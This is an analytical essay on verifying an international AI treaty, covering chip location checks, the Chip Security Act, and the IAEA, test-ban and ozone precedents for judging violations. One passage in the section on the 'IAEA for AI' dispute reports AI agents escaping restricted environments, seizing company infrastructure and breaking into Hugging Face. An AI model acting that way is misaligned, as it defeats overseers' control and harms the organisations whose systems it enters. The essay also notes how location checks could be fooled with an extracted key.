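Location checks are the most advanced of the new methods. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so a chip supposedly in Singapore but actually in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

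Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that Nvidia has built its own location software. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it could answer from a computer in the permitted country. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which still needs a lot of research. It argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling projects, since the smugglers would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

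The United States may soon require checks on where advanced chips go. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters secure these chips with a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared the bill to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

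The act might not lead to electronic tracking, because the version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose periodic audits at the customer's site instead. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a customer could move the chips, or bring them back, before the auditors arrive. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is sound, and the IAEA makes visits at two hours' notice to prevent this kind of concealment.

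The Chip Security Act is also a national export control, so it would do little to reassure China about American training runs. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, but China has little reason to accept an American law as proof that the chips have neither. A treaty would need a tracking system that both sides could examine.

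#### From location to use

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could store occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The developer would explain how the run produced them, and inspectors would check the explanation. Under other proposals, chips would have a built-in limit on computation or would stop working without a regularly renewed licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues include several such mechanisms in their plan and admit that those involving hardware changes are not ready.

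In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues apply the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations to AI. They judge each verification method by how likely it is to quickly catch a determined major government cheating, how often it would raise false alarms, and how well it would protect secrets. They recommend six largely independent layers of checks, some in the chips, some in devices attached to them, and some that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A government would have to defeat all the layers to cheat safely. But engineers have not yet built much of the technology or seriously tested it against attack.

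Protecting secrets is especially important in AI inspections because an inspector who sees too much of a training run could learn how to repeat it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that research now could lower the costs and security risks of verification before governments negotiate. Harack is more pessimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, because those rules face severe political obstacles. Large data centres are a better place to start because they don't move.

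### Experience with other weapons

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other arrangements and concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification. Its clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, with more than 50,000 staff. Other countries learned the programme's scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

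Experts later studied how to add inspections, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. It worried that inspections could expose commercial secrets, and its ambassador said that a country could still cheat by hiding work in undeclared facilities. AI companies and governments are likely to raise both objections.

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the nuclear rules. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which can start within 12 hours of notification. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the governing council can stop the inspection. An AI treaty could copy this rule, since chips are easier to move than reactors. However, no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse each other openly.

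The START treaties between the United States and Russia allowed inspections of missile sites, and under the original treaty inspectors watched some factories around the clock. A similar two-country deal could suit the United States and China because it avoids long negotiations with other countries. Such a deal can also collapse quickly. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation six months later.

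The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group whose members coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. It decides by consensus, and Russia has used this to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods. Such delays would be particularly harmful to controls on AI chips, which manufacturers replace with new models every year or two.

Wasil and colleagues also recommend rewards for joining and a strong technical staff. They think skilled people may not want to work for an agency that only polices others, which is plausible given how well AI companies pay. But five cases cannot prove that inspections made the difference, and it was an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, that revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then investigated. Verification seems to work best when inspectors can follow up on what other people tell them.

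### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, wrote that states act together only after they agree that a danger exists and what it is. Everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do, but nobody had yet established how AI might cause a global catastrophe. Afina and Lewis similarly found no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk and thought the fear of one was distracting governments from existing harms such as discrimination.

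Röhrlich thinks this oversimplifies nuclear history. Agreement on the danger grew along with the institutions, and world leaders did not simply decide after Hiroshima to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved in early nuclear policy believed that they could not prevent it, and the IAEA was not founded until more than ten years after the bombing.

The evidence about AI has also changed since 2023. Robert Trager's December 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay recounts how, that spring, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restricted environments, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident makes loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though it was not a catastrophe. Stewart's condition still isn't met, because the two governments that matter most have not agreed on what they need to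 prevent.

#### Can anyone contain it?

The other main objection is that no small group can keep AI to itself. Afina and Lewis write that a nuclear bomb requires materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mainly software. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but competitors can learn to make them, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and people can copy knowledge and finished models without limit.

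Backovsky and Bryson reply in *Going Nuclear?* that digital technology is physical too. Computation takes chips, energy and space, and its infrastructure needs guarding much as a power plant does. This is a good answer for training, which needs thousands of chips, but a weaker one for copying and running an existing model.

The gap between closed and open-weight models suggests how quickly capabilities spread. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. The IAEA also aims to detect missing plutonium from used fuel within three months. An AI inspectorate that took that long to notice a dangerous new model might find that a similar one was already available for download.

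The problem for a treaty is probably smaller than these gaps suggest. Leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gaps are longer. Developers of open-weight models also need large training runs, and a treaty that included China and the United States would limit those too. But such a treaty could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, so its limits would have to apply before release.

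#### General purposes and military ones

Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Most uses of AI are also commercial. A rule against "dangerous" AI would therefore have to separate prohibited from permitted forms of a technology that hospitals and banks use every day.

Röhrlich replies that states bargained over the nuclear line too, and that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where it lies. Iran's enrichment programme is an example, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Röhrlich is right that negotiators can create a line where technology offers none. But nuclear negotiators could define theirs by something instruments can measure, such as whether uranium is enriched to 20 per cent. An AI model's weights are the same whether someone uses the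 model to design a medicine or a poison.

#### Other models, and what to copy

The critics prefer other institutions. Afina and Lewis suggest approving products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, and having an international body assess the evidence. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards organisations like those for aviation and telecommunications. Trager, who thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI is unlikely for now, proposes a dedicated standards body modelled on the boards that oversee global finance. These institutions would suit companies that sell their products openly and want access to foreign markets, but they were not designed to find secret government projects.

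Some supporters of the comparison want to copy less than the critics assume. Backovsky and Bryson value the IAEA mainly for its independence and for combining technical and political skills in one organisation. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. An AI agency could aim for similar independence regardless of what its inspectors count. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, adds that an AI agreement need not be permanent, because its purpose would be to gain time for safety research. On this view, an agreement could be worth having even if some AI development eventually escaped it.

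### A significant quantity of computation

The IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium tells inspectors how much missing material should worry them. The closest AI equivalent would be the number of undeclared chips that could train a dangerous model before anyone noticed. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that proposals often use 10²⁵ operations as the first ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second as the limit for a cluster. The second figure corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, smaller numbers of chips would take this long:

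| Undeclared H100 chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours |

Real training runs take two or three times as long as they would if chips worked at full speed, which they rarely do. Inspectors looking for 1,000 missing chips would have months to find them under a ceiling of 10²⁵, but a few weeks under the ceiling of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. Hidden chips can also train one model after another, whereas a state can use diverted plutonium in only one bomb.

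Either ceiling is also much harder to justify. Critics of the 8 kilograms could point to the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb and calculate what a smaller amount would do. There is no similar calculation of how much danger a given number of operations creates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) openly treats training compute as a proxy. It says that it would be better to approve a model because its developer has shown it to be safe, but that this goal is difficult to define with today's understanding.

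An expert group like the IAEA's Standing Advisory Group could still narrow the choice. It could report, for instance, the smallest training run that has produced a model able to carry out a given cyberattack unaided. Developers are best placed to know this figure, as weapons designers were for plutonium, but they have commercial reasons to want it high. Government testing institutes could serve as more neutral members if companies gave them training compute records and access to the models. The group would have to keep revising the figure as training becomes more efficient. Governments would then have to decide how much safety margin to add and how many inspections to pay for.

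### Evidence from outside

AI development leaves no trace in the atmosphere for inspectors to sample, so an AI inspectorate would have to combine several partial sources of evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten methods of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres, and groups them by how much cooperation they need. The methods that need little or no cooperation include satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

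Satellite images can show a large building, its cooling equipment and its grid connection. Radar and thermal images can help to estimate energy use, and Krawec suggests that researchers test how well they work on data centres. None of these images would distinguish a forbidden training run from a busy cloud service, and a government could put its chips in an industrial site that already uses a lot of power. Images are more useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

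Whistleblowers could fill part of that gap, as they did with Biopreparat. A frontier training run involves many engineers, and some of them may object to breaking a treaty or want to move abroad. But Biopreparat had run for 16 years before the first defection, and inspectors under an AI treaty would need to learn of a violation within weeks.

Factory records might come closest to doing what the air samples do for ozone. If inspectors knew how many advanced chips the few manufacturers had made, they could subtract those they had located and those that owners had verifiably destroyed:

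chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips destroyed

Suppose 10 million chips had been made and 500,000 were missing. The missing chips would be enough for five clusters of 100,000, but the calculation would not show who had them, just as measurements from a remote air station cannot show which country released a gas. The calculation would need honest figures from factories in Taiwan, China and elsewhere, and it would be least reliable for chips that companies sold before a register existed.

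## Who decides that a state has broken the rules

If a count showed that 500,000 AI chips were missing, somebody would still have to decide whether a government had broken the treaty or only kept poor records. Existing treaties differ in who makes this decision and how. At the IAEA, a board of governments votes. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, each government draws its own conclusion from shared measurements. Under the Montreal Protocol, a small committee negotiates with the country concerned, usually with an offer of help before anyone considers penalties.

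### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute sets out the nuclear procedure. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, divides it into five steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to put it right at once.
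5. The Board reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

Thirteen of the IAEA Board's 35 members have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 to two-year terms, as Wasil and colleagues explain. A finding of non-compliance needs only a majority of the votes cast, so abstentions don't count.

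People use their judgement at every step of the procedure, although the statute makes it look almost automatic. According to *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015), inspectors first try to clear up a problem on the spot. If they can't, the head of the safeguards department decides whether to take it to the Director General, who may approach the government privately before telling the Board. In North Korea in the early 1990s, the first unexplained difference was 60 grams of nuclear material, less than the 100 grams that technically counted as a discrepancy. Staff argued about whether to report it and eventually did.

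Nobody has defined non-compliance, which surprises Carlson (2022, *IAEA safeguards*) because the term has such serious consequences. Carlson takes it to mean a fundamental breach of the agreement. Under paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, the Board can act if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so it doesn't need proof that a state has diverted material to weapons. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson suggests that the Board should then ask whether diversion is more likely than not, but thinks a refusal to cooperate can be enough by itself.

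Since 2003 the agency's staff have described what a state did without necessarily calling it non-compliance. Findlay approves, because the Board then has to take responsibility for the verdict. The practice also let Iran argue that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it in 2006, since the inspectors had never concluded that it was in non-compliance. Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department until 2005, calls this argument incorrect. He wants every special report on a state to count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General says otherwise.

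### South Korea and Iran

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. Inspectors then documented other undeclared work, including a 1982 experiment in separating plutonium. The amounts reported in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) are tiny. The lasers produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to an average of about 10 per cent, which contained roughly a millionth of a significant quantity. The fuel in the plutonium experiment contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, while a significant quantity is 8 kg.

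South Korea's conduct was more worrying than the amounts of nuclear material involved. Inspectors had found particles containing plutonium in 1997, but the government did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004. It had also refused two requests to visit its laser research centre. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

In November 2004 the Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, read out a conclusion the Board had agreed without a vote: the failure to report was "of serious concern", but the quantities were not significant and there was no sign the experiments had continued (IAEA (2004)). Because the Board made no finding of non-compliance, it had no duty to tell the Security Council.

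Goldschmidt calls this an unfortunate precedent, set at least partly for political reasons. Findlay reports that American officials were divided. Some did not want an ally treated like Iran, while John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, suggested that reporting South Korea would help show that the country was not seeking weapons. Others suspected Bolton of wanting a precedent to use against Iran. The American ambassador finally argued that the case was not worth reporting.

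The case for leniency was reasonable, since the experiments were small and South Korea had disclosed the laser work itself. But the Board could have taken the middle course it had used for Libya eight months earlier. Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme and agreed to give it up. The Board found it in non-compliance, praised its cooperation and reported it to the Council "for information purposes only", and no penalty followed.

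Iran had concealed far more, including work on enrichment, and the Director General reported in November 2003 that it had breached its obligations. The Board still waited almost two years to find it in non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and were trying to negotiate a settlement. The suspension collapsed in August 2005. The Board has passed many resolutions on Iran since then, including these five:

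| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Finds non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Demands an account of its uranium and access to it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 |

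Twice the Board found noncompliance but delayed reporting it to the Council, to leave time for diplomacy. The statute requires a report but sets no deadline. Governments' positions also changed. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December, but both voted against reporting it in 2026.

### After the June 2025 finding

The 2025 case began with uranium particles that inspectors had found at sites where Iran had declared no nuclear work. The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), noted the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The agency had linked the sites to a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated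 equipment from the programme until 2018, and inspectors did not know where it had gone. The Board found that Iran's lack of cooperation since 2019 was non-compliance, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, according to a later agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.

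In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. In November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely, because Russia and China have vetoes. UN sanctions had already returned in 2025. The Council had lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal on the condition that, if a member of the deal complained, they would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of a veto, so Russia and China could not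 block the sanctions' return, though they dispute that the European governments used the clause validly.

The IAEA can now verify very little in Iran. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026 but have had no access to the bombed sites. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes that over 200 kg of the uranium is still at one site. It aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of such material within a month, but it has been unable to check this stock for almost 18 months.

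The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but it did not conclude that Iran had done so. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested a gradual return of inspectors. Iran's ambassador says that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". Safeguards agreements allow delays when a site is unsafe, as Carlson notes, but the state must then promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its work. Iran has also withheld reports on its nuclear material, which it could supply without giving inspectors access to the bombed sites.

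### Technical finding, political act or pretext

Supporters of the June 2025 resolution can point to six years of unanswered questions about physical evidence. The Board did not claim that Iran was building a bomb, and under paragraph 19 it did not have to. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said after the attacks that the agency had no indication of a systematic programme to make a nuclear weapon. A state can break its safeguards agreement without having a weapons programme, so Grossi's statement was not an admission that the finding was wrong, although critics often treat it as one.

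Iran calls the resolution political. Common Dreams' *How the US and Israel Used Rafael Grossi to Hijack the IAEA* makes the same case, noting that only 19 of the 35 members voted for it and that the United States had contacted eight member governments beforehand. Lobbying is normal in a body of governments and does not make the evidence false. The Board's treatment of South Korea is harder for it to justify, because South Korea had also hidden experiments and delayed inspectors, yet the Board made no formal finding against it. South Korea's later cooperation explains much of the difference, though probably not all of it.

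Under the statute, governments decide whether a state has broken the rules, so some politics is unavoidable. When the Board reported Iran in September 2026, Russia, China and Iran objected that this risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". But the inspectors' evidence can be sound even if governments choose when to act on it for political reasons, and that seems to be what happened with the 2025 finding.

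A more serious accusation came from Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, who called the resolution a "final pretext" for the Israeli attack, according to Dawn. Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility* reports that Israel did not use the resolution to justify the attack. But Israel's foreign ministry welcomed the finding as confirmation of a "systematic clandestine nuclear weapons programme", a claim that went well beyond what the Board had found. Grossi said the agency's report "could hardly be a basis for military action", according to News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report ‘hardly’ justification for attack on Iran*.

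The vote is unlikely to have caused the attack, because an operation of that size takes far more than a day to prepare. It may still have made the attack easier to justify abroad. The sequence also harmed verification, because other governments may now worry that an enemy will use what they tell inspectors or what inspectors publish about them.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Governments went to war in Iraq although nuclear inspectors had found no revived nuclear weapons programme. The Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in November 2002, and inspectors returned that month after almost four years away. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, while a separate UN commission under Hans Blix dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

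The American case relied partly on claims that the IAEA could check. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the agency's experts concluded that Iraq had probably wanted them for rockets. They also found that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. By 7 March the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that it had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme.

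American and British leaders had some reason for distrust, because inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 and Blix still had unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons. ElBaradei had asked for a few more months, but the United States and Britain gave up seeking a further Council resolution and invaded on 20 March. An American-led team of more than a thousand people then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

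The inspectors had been right, but they had no power over the decision. Their public report still let other governments test the American claims before the war, and several cited it when they refused their support.

### Shared data and separate judgements

The test-ban treaty avoids a vote on the technical finding. Its monitoring network, which developed partly from the trials of the Group of Scientific Experts, should eventually have 321 stations and 16 laboratories:

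| Part of the network | Planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | Waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at half of them also gases |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Radioactivity in samples from the stations |

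The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Analysts there work out where and when each event happened and filter out those that look natural. Governments that have signed the treaty can get the analysis and the raw data. The analysts do not declare that a country has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgement to states.

For example, when North Korea tested a nuclear device in February 2013, the test-ban treaty organisation's monitoring network recorded the shock at once, and the organisation announced an unusual seismic event that looked like an explosion. Governments called it a nuclear test the same day, partly because North Korea had announced one. Radioactive xenon confirming the test did not reach a station in Japan until 55 days later.

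A government can also misjudge an event. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a bomb at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used data from the prototype network and other stations to place the event under the sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and concluded that it was an earthquake. The US government dropped the accusation that autumn. The mistake was fairly easy to correct because scientists outside the government had the recordings.

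If the treaty enters into force, states will still vote on whether to inspect the site of a suspected test. Any member will be able to request an on-site inspection, and an Executive Council of 51 states will have 96 hours to decide. Approval will need 30 votes, and no state will have a veto. This settles who can order an inspection, which the experts of 1958 left open.

Because the analysts don't decide whether a state has broken the rules, they avoid much of the pressure that the IAEA faces, and governments can respond without waiting for a meeting. But governments may not reach a common verdict. A government can ignore an ally's nuclear test or claim that a rival's earthquake was one, and other governments have to decide whom to believe.

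### Help before penalties

Under the Montreal Protocol, a case usually begins with a country's own figures, from which the Ozone Secretariat may notice that the country has used more of a chemical than its limit allows. Another Party can also raise a concern, or a government can report that it expects to miss a limit. The case goes to the Implementation Committee, which has ten Parties, two from each of five regions.

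The committee asks the government what went wrong and looks for an "amicable solution", often a plan that lowers the country's limit each year until it is back in compliance. A Party involved in a case cannot help write or adopt the committee's recommendation. The Meeting of the Parties then decides, and can offer technical or financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's treaty rights, including its right to trade in controlled substances with other Parties.

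Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it warned that it could not end CFC production on time. As an industrialised Party, it was not eligible for the Multilateral Fund. That December the Parties supported international aid for Russia, on condition that it supplied data and a plan and restricted its CFC exports. Russia objected to the restriction but accepted the aid. With money from the Global Environment Facility and donor governments, it closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000, almost five years late. A purely punitive response might have driven Russia out of the treaty, and its factories would probably have kept running.

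This approach gives governments a reason to admit problems early. It works best when a country lacks money or competent officials and its reports are roughly honest. The committee can do much less when the reports show no problem but atmospheric measurements do, as with HFC-23, because officials can't negotiate a plan to cut emissions that no government acknowledges.

### What AI treaty proposals would do

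Proposals for AI agreements tend to describe how to detect violations in much more detail than how to judge whether one has occurred. Finke finds two main ideas about what should follow a violation. Most authors expect the usual responses to a broken treaty, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Others would have members hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt a rival's AI development by withholding a key.

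The draft by Scher and colleagues is closest to the IAEA model. Its technical body would inspect and report to an Executive Council with two members, the United States and China. Each would have a veto, so the council could not find against either country without its consent. The draft also provides for "protective actions" against a government or other actor that seems to be developing superintelligence. These would begin with steps like sanctions and could escalate to sabotage or military force.

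| Proposal | Who would judge | What could follow | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The Executive Council; members when they take protective actions | Sanctions and, in extreme cases, force | IAEA Board, but with two members |
| Conventional treaty, as described by Finke | The members, perhaps then the Security Council | Sanctions and loss of reputation | IAEA |
| Shared keys, as described by Finke | Each member | A halt to another member's AI development | Test-ban treaty, with a penalty added |
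| Certification, proposed by Trager and colleagues | An international organisation | Loss of trade | Ozone trade rules |

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, instead includes an international tribunal. None of the three existing arrangements has judges decide whether a state has broken the rules. A court could be more consistent than the Board was with South Korea and Iran, but it would still depend on governments to carry out its rulings.

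A plan that leaves final enforcement to the Security Council would be hard to apply to the two leading AI developers, the United States and China, because both are permanent members and could veto any measure against themselves. Wasil cites the ban on chemical weapons as a warning. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the Council. Finke therefore assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which would matter most if countries still had a lot to gain from trading with each other.

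Shared keys would avoid the veto, but they would make a mistaken judgement far more dangerous. When American officials misread the 1997 earthquake, their mistake did not shut anything down in Russia. A government with a key could shut down a rival's data centres because of an error in a computer log, or threaten to do so in an unrelated trade dispute. The technical evidence would have to be very good, and outsiders would need to see enough of it to expose a false accusation.

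The United States and China might prefer to settle complaints between themselves. Under the START treaties, American and Russian officials met in a confidential commission and decided by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, this worked for disputes under the first treaty. But under New START, Russia stopped attending after October 2021, and the US State Department declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. As under the test-ban treaty, each side decided for itself whether the other had complied, and neither could appeal to anyone else.

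#### Time to reach a verdict

The Board took 15 months after its 2025 finding to report to the Council. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 12 days. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to stop suspicious activity before governments agreed whether it was a violation.

Paragraph 18 of the model nuclear safeguards agreement is a mild version of this. It lets the Board demand "essential and urgent" action without first finding non-compliance. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General could change a training limit for 30 days without the council's approval. A similar power to halt work at a suspect data centre would give inspectors time to investigate, though the treaty might have to provide compensation for a developer that turned out to be innocent.

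The test in paragraph 19 would also be useful in an AI treaty. A forbidden training run leaves so little evidence that inspectors might never prove it took place. If the treaty treated an unjustified refusal of access as a violation, inspectors would not need that proof. The treaty would need to define which refusals were justified, since a developer may have real secrets to protect and a damaged site may be unsafe to enter.

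The ozone committee has had less influence on these proposals, perhaps because they mainly address deliberate cheating by a great power. Many violations would probably be more ordinary, such as a late chip inventory or a national regulator with too few engineers to inspect the country's data centres. A plan and technical help would do more to fix these problems than a vote of condemnation.
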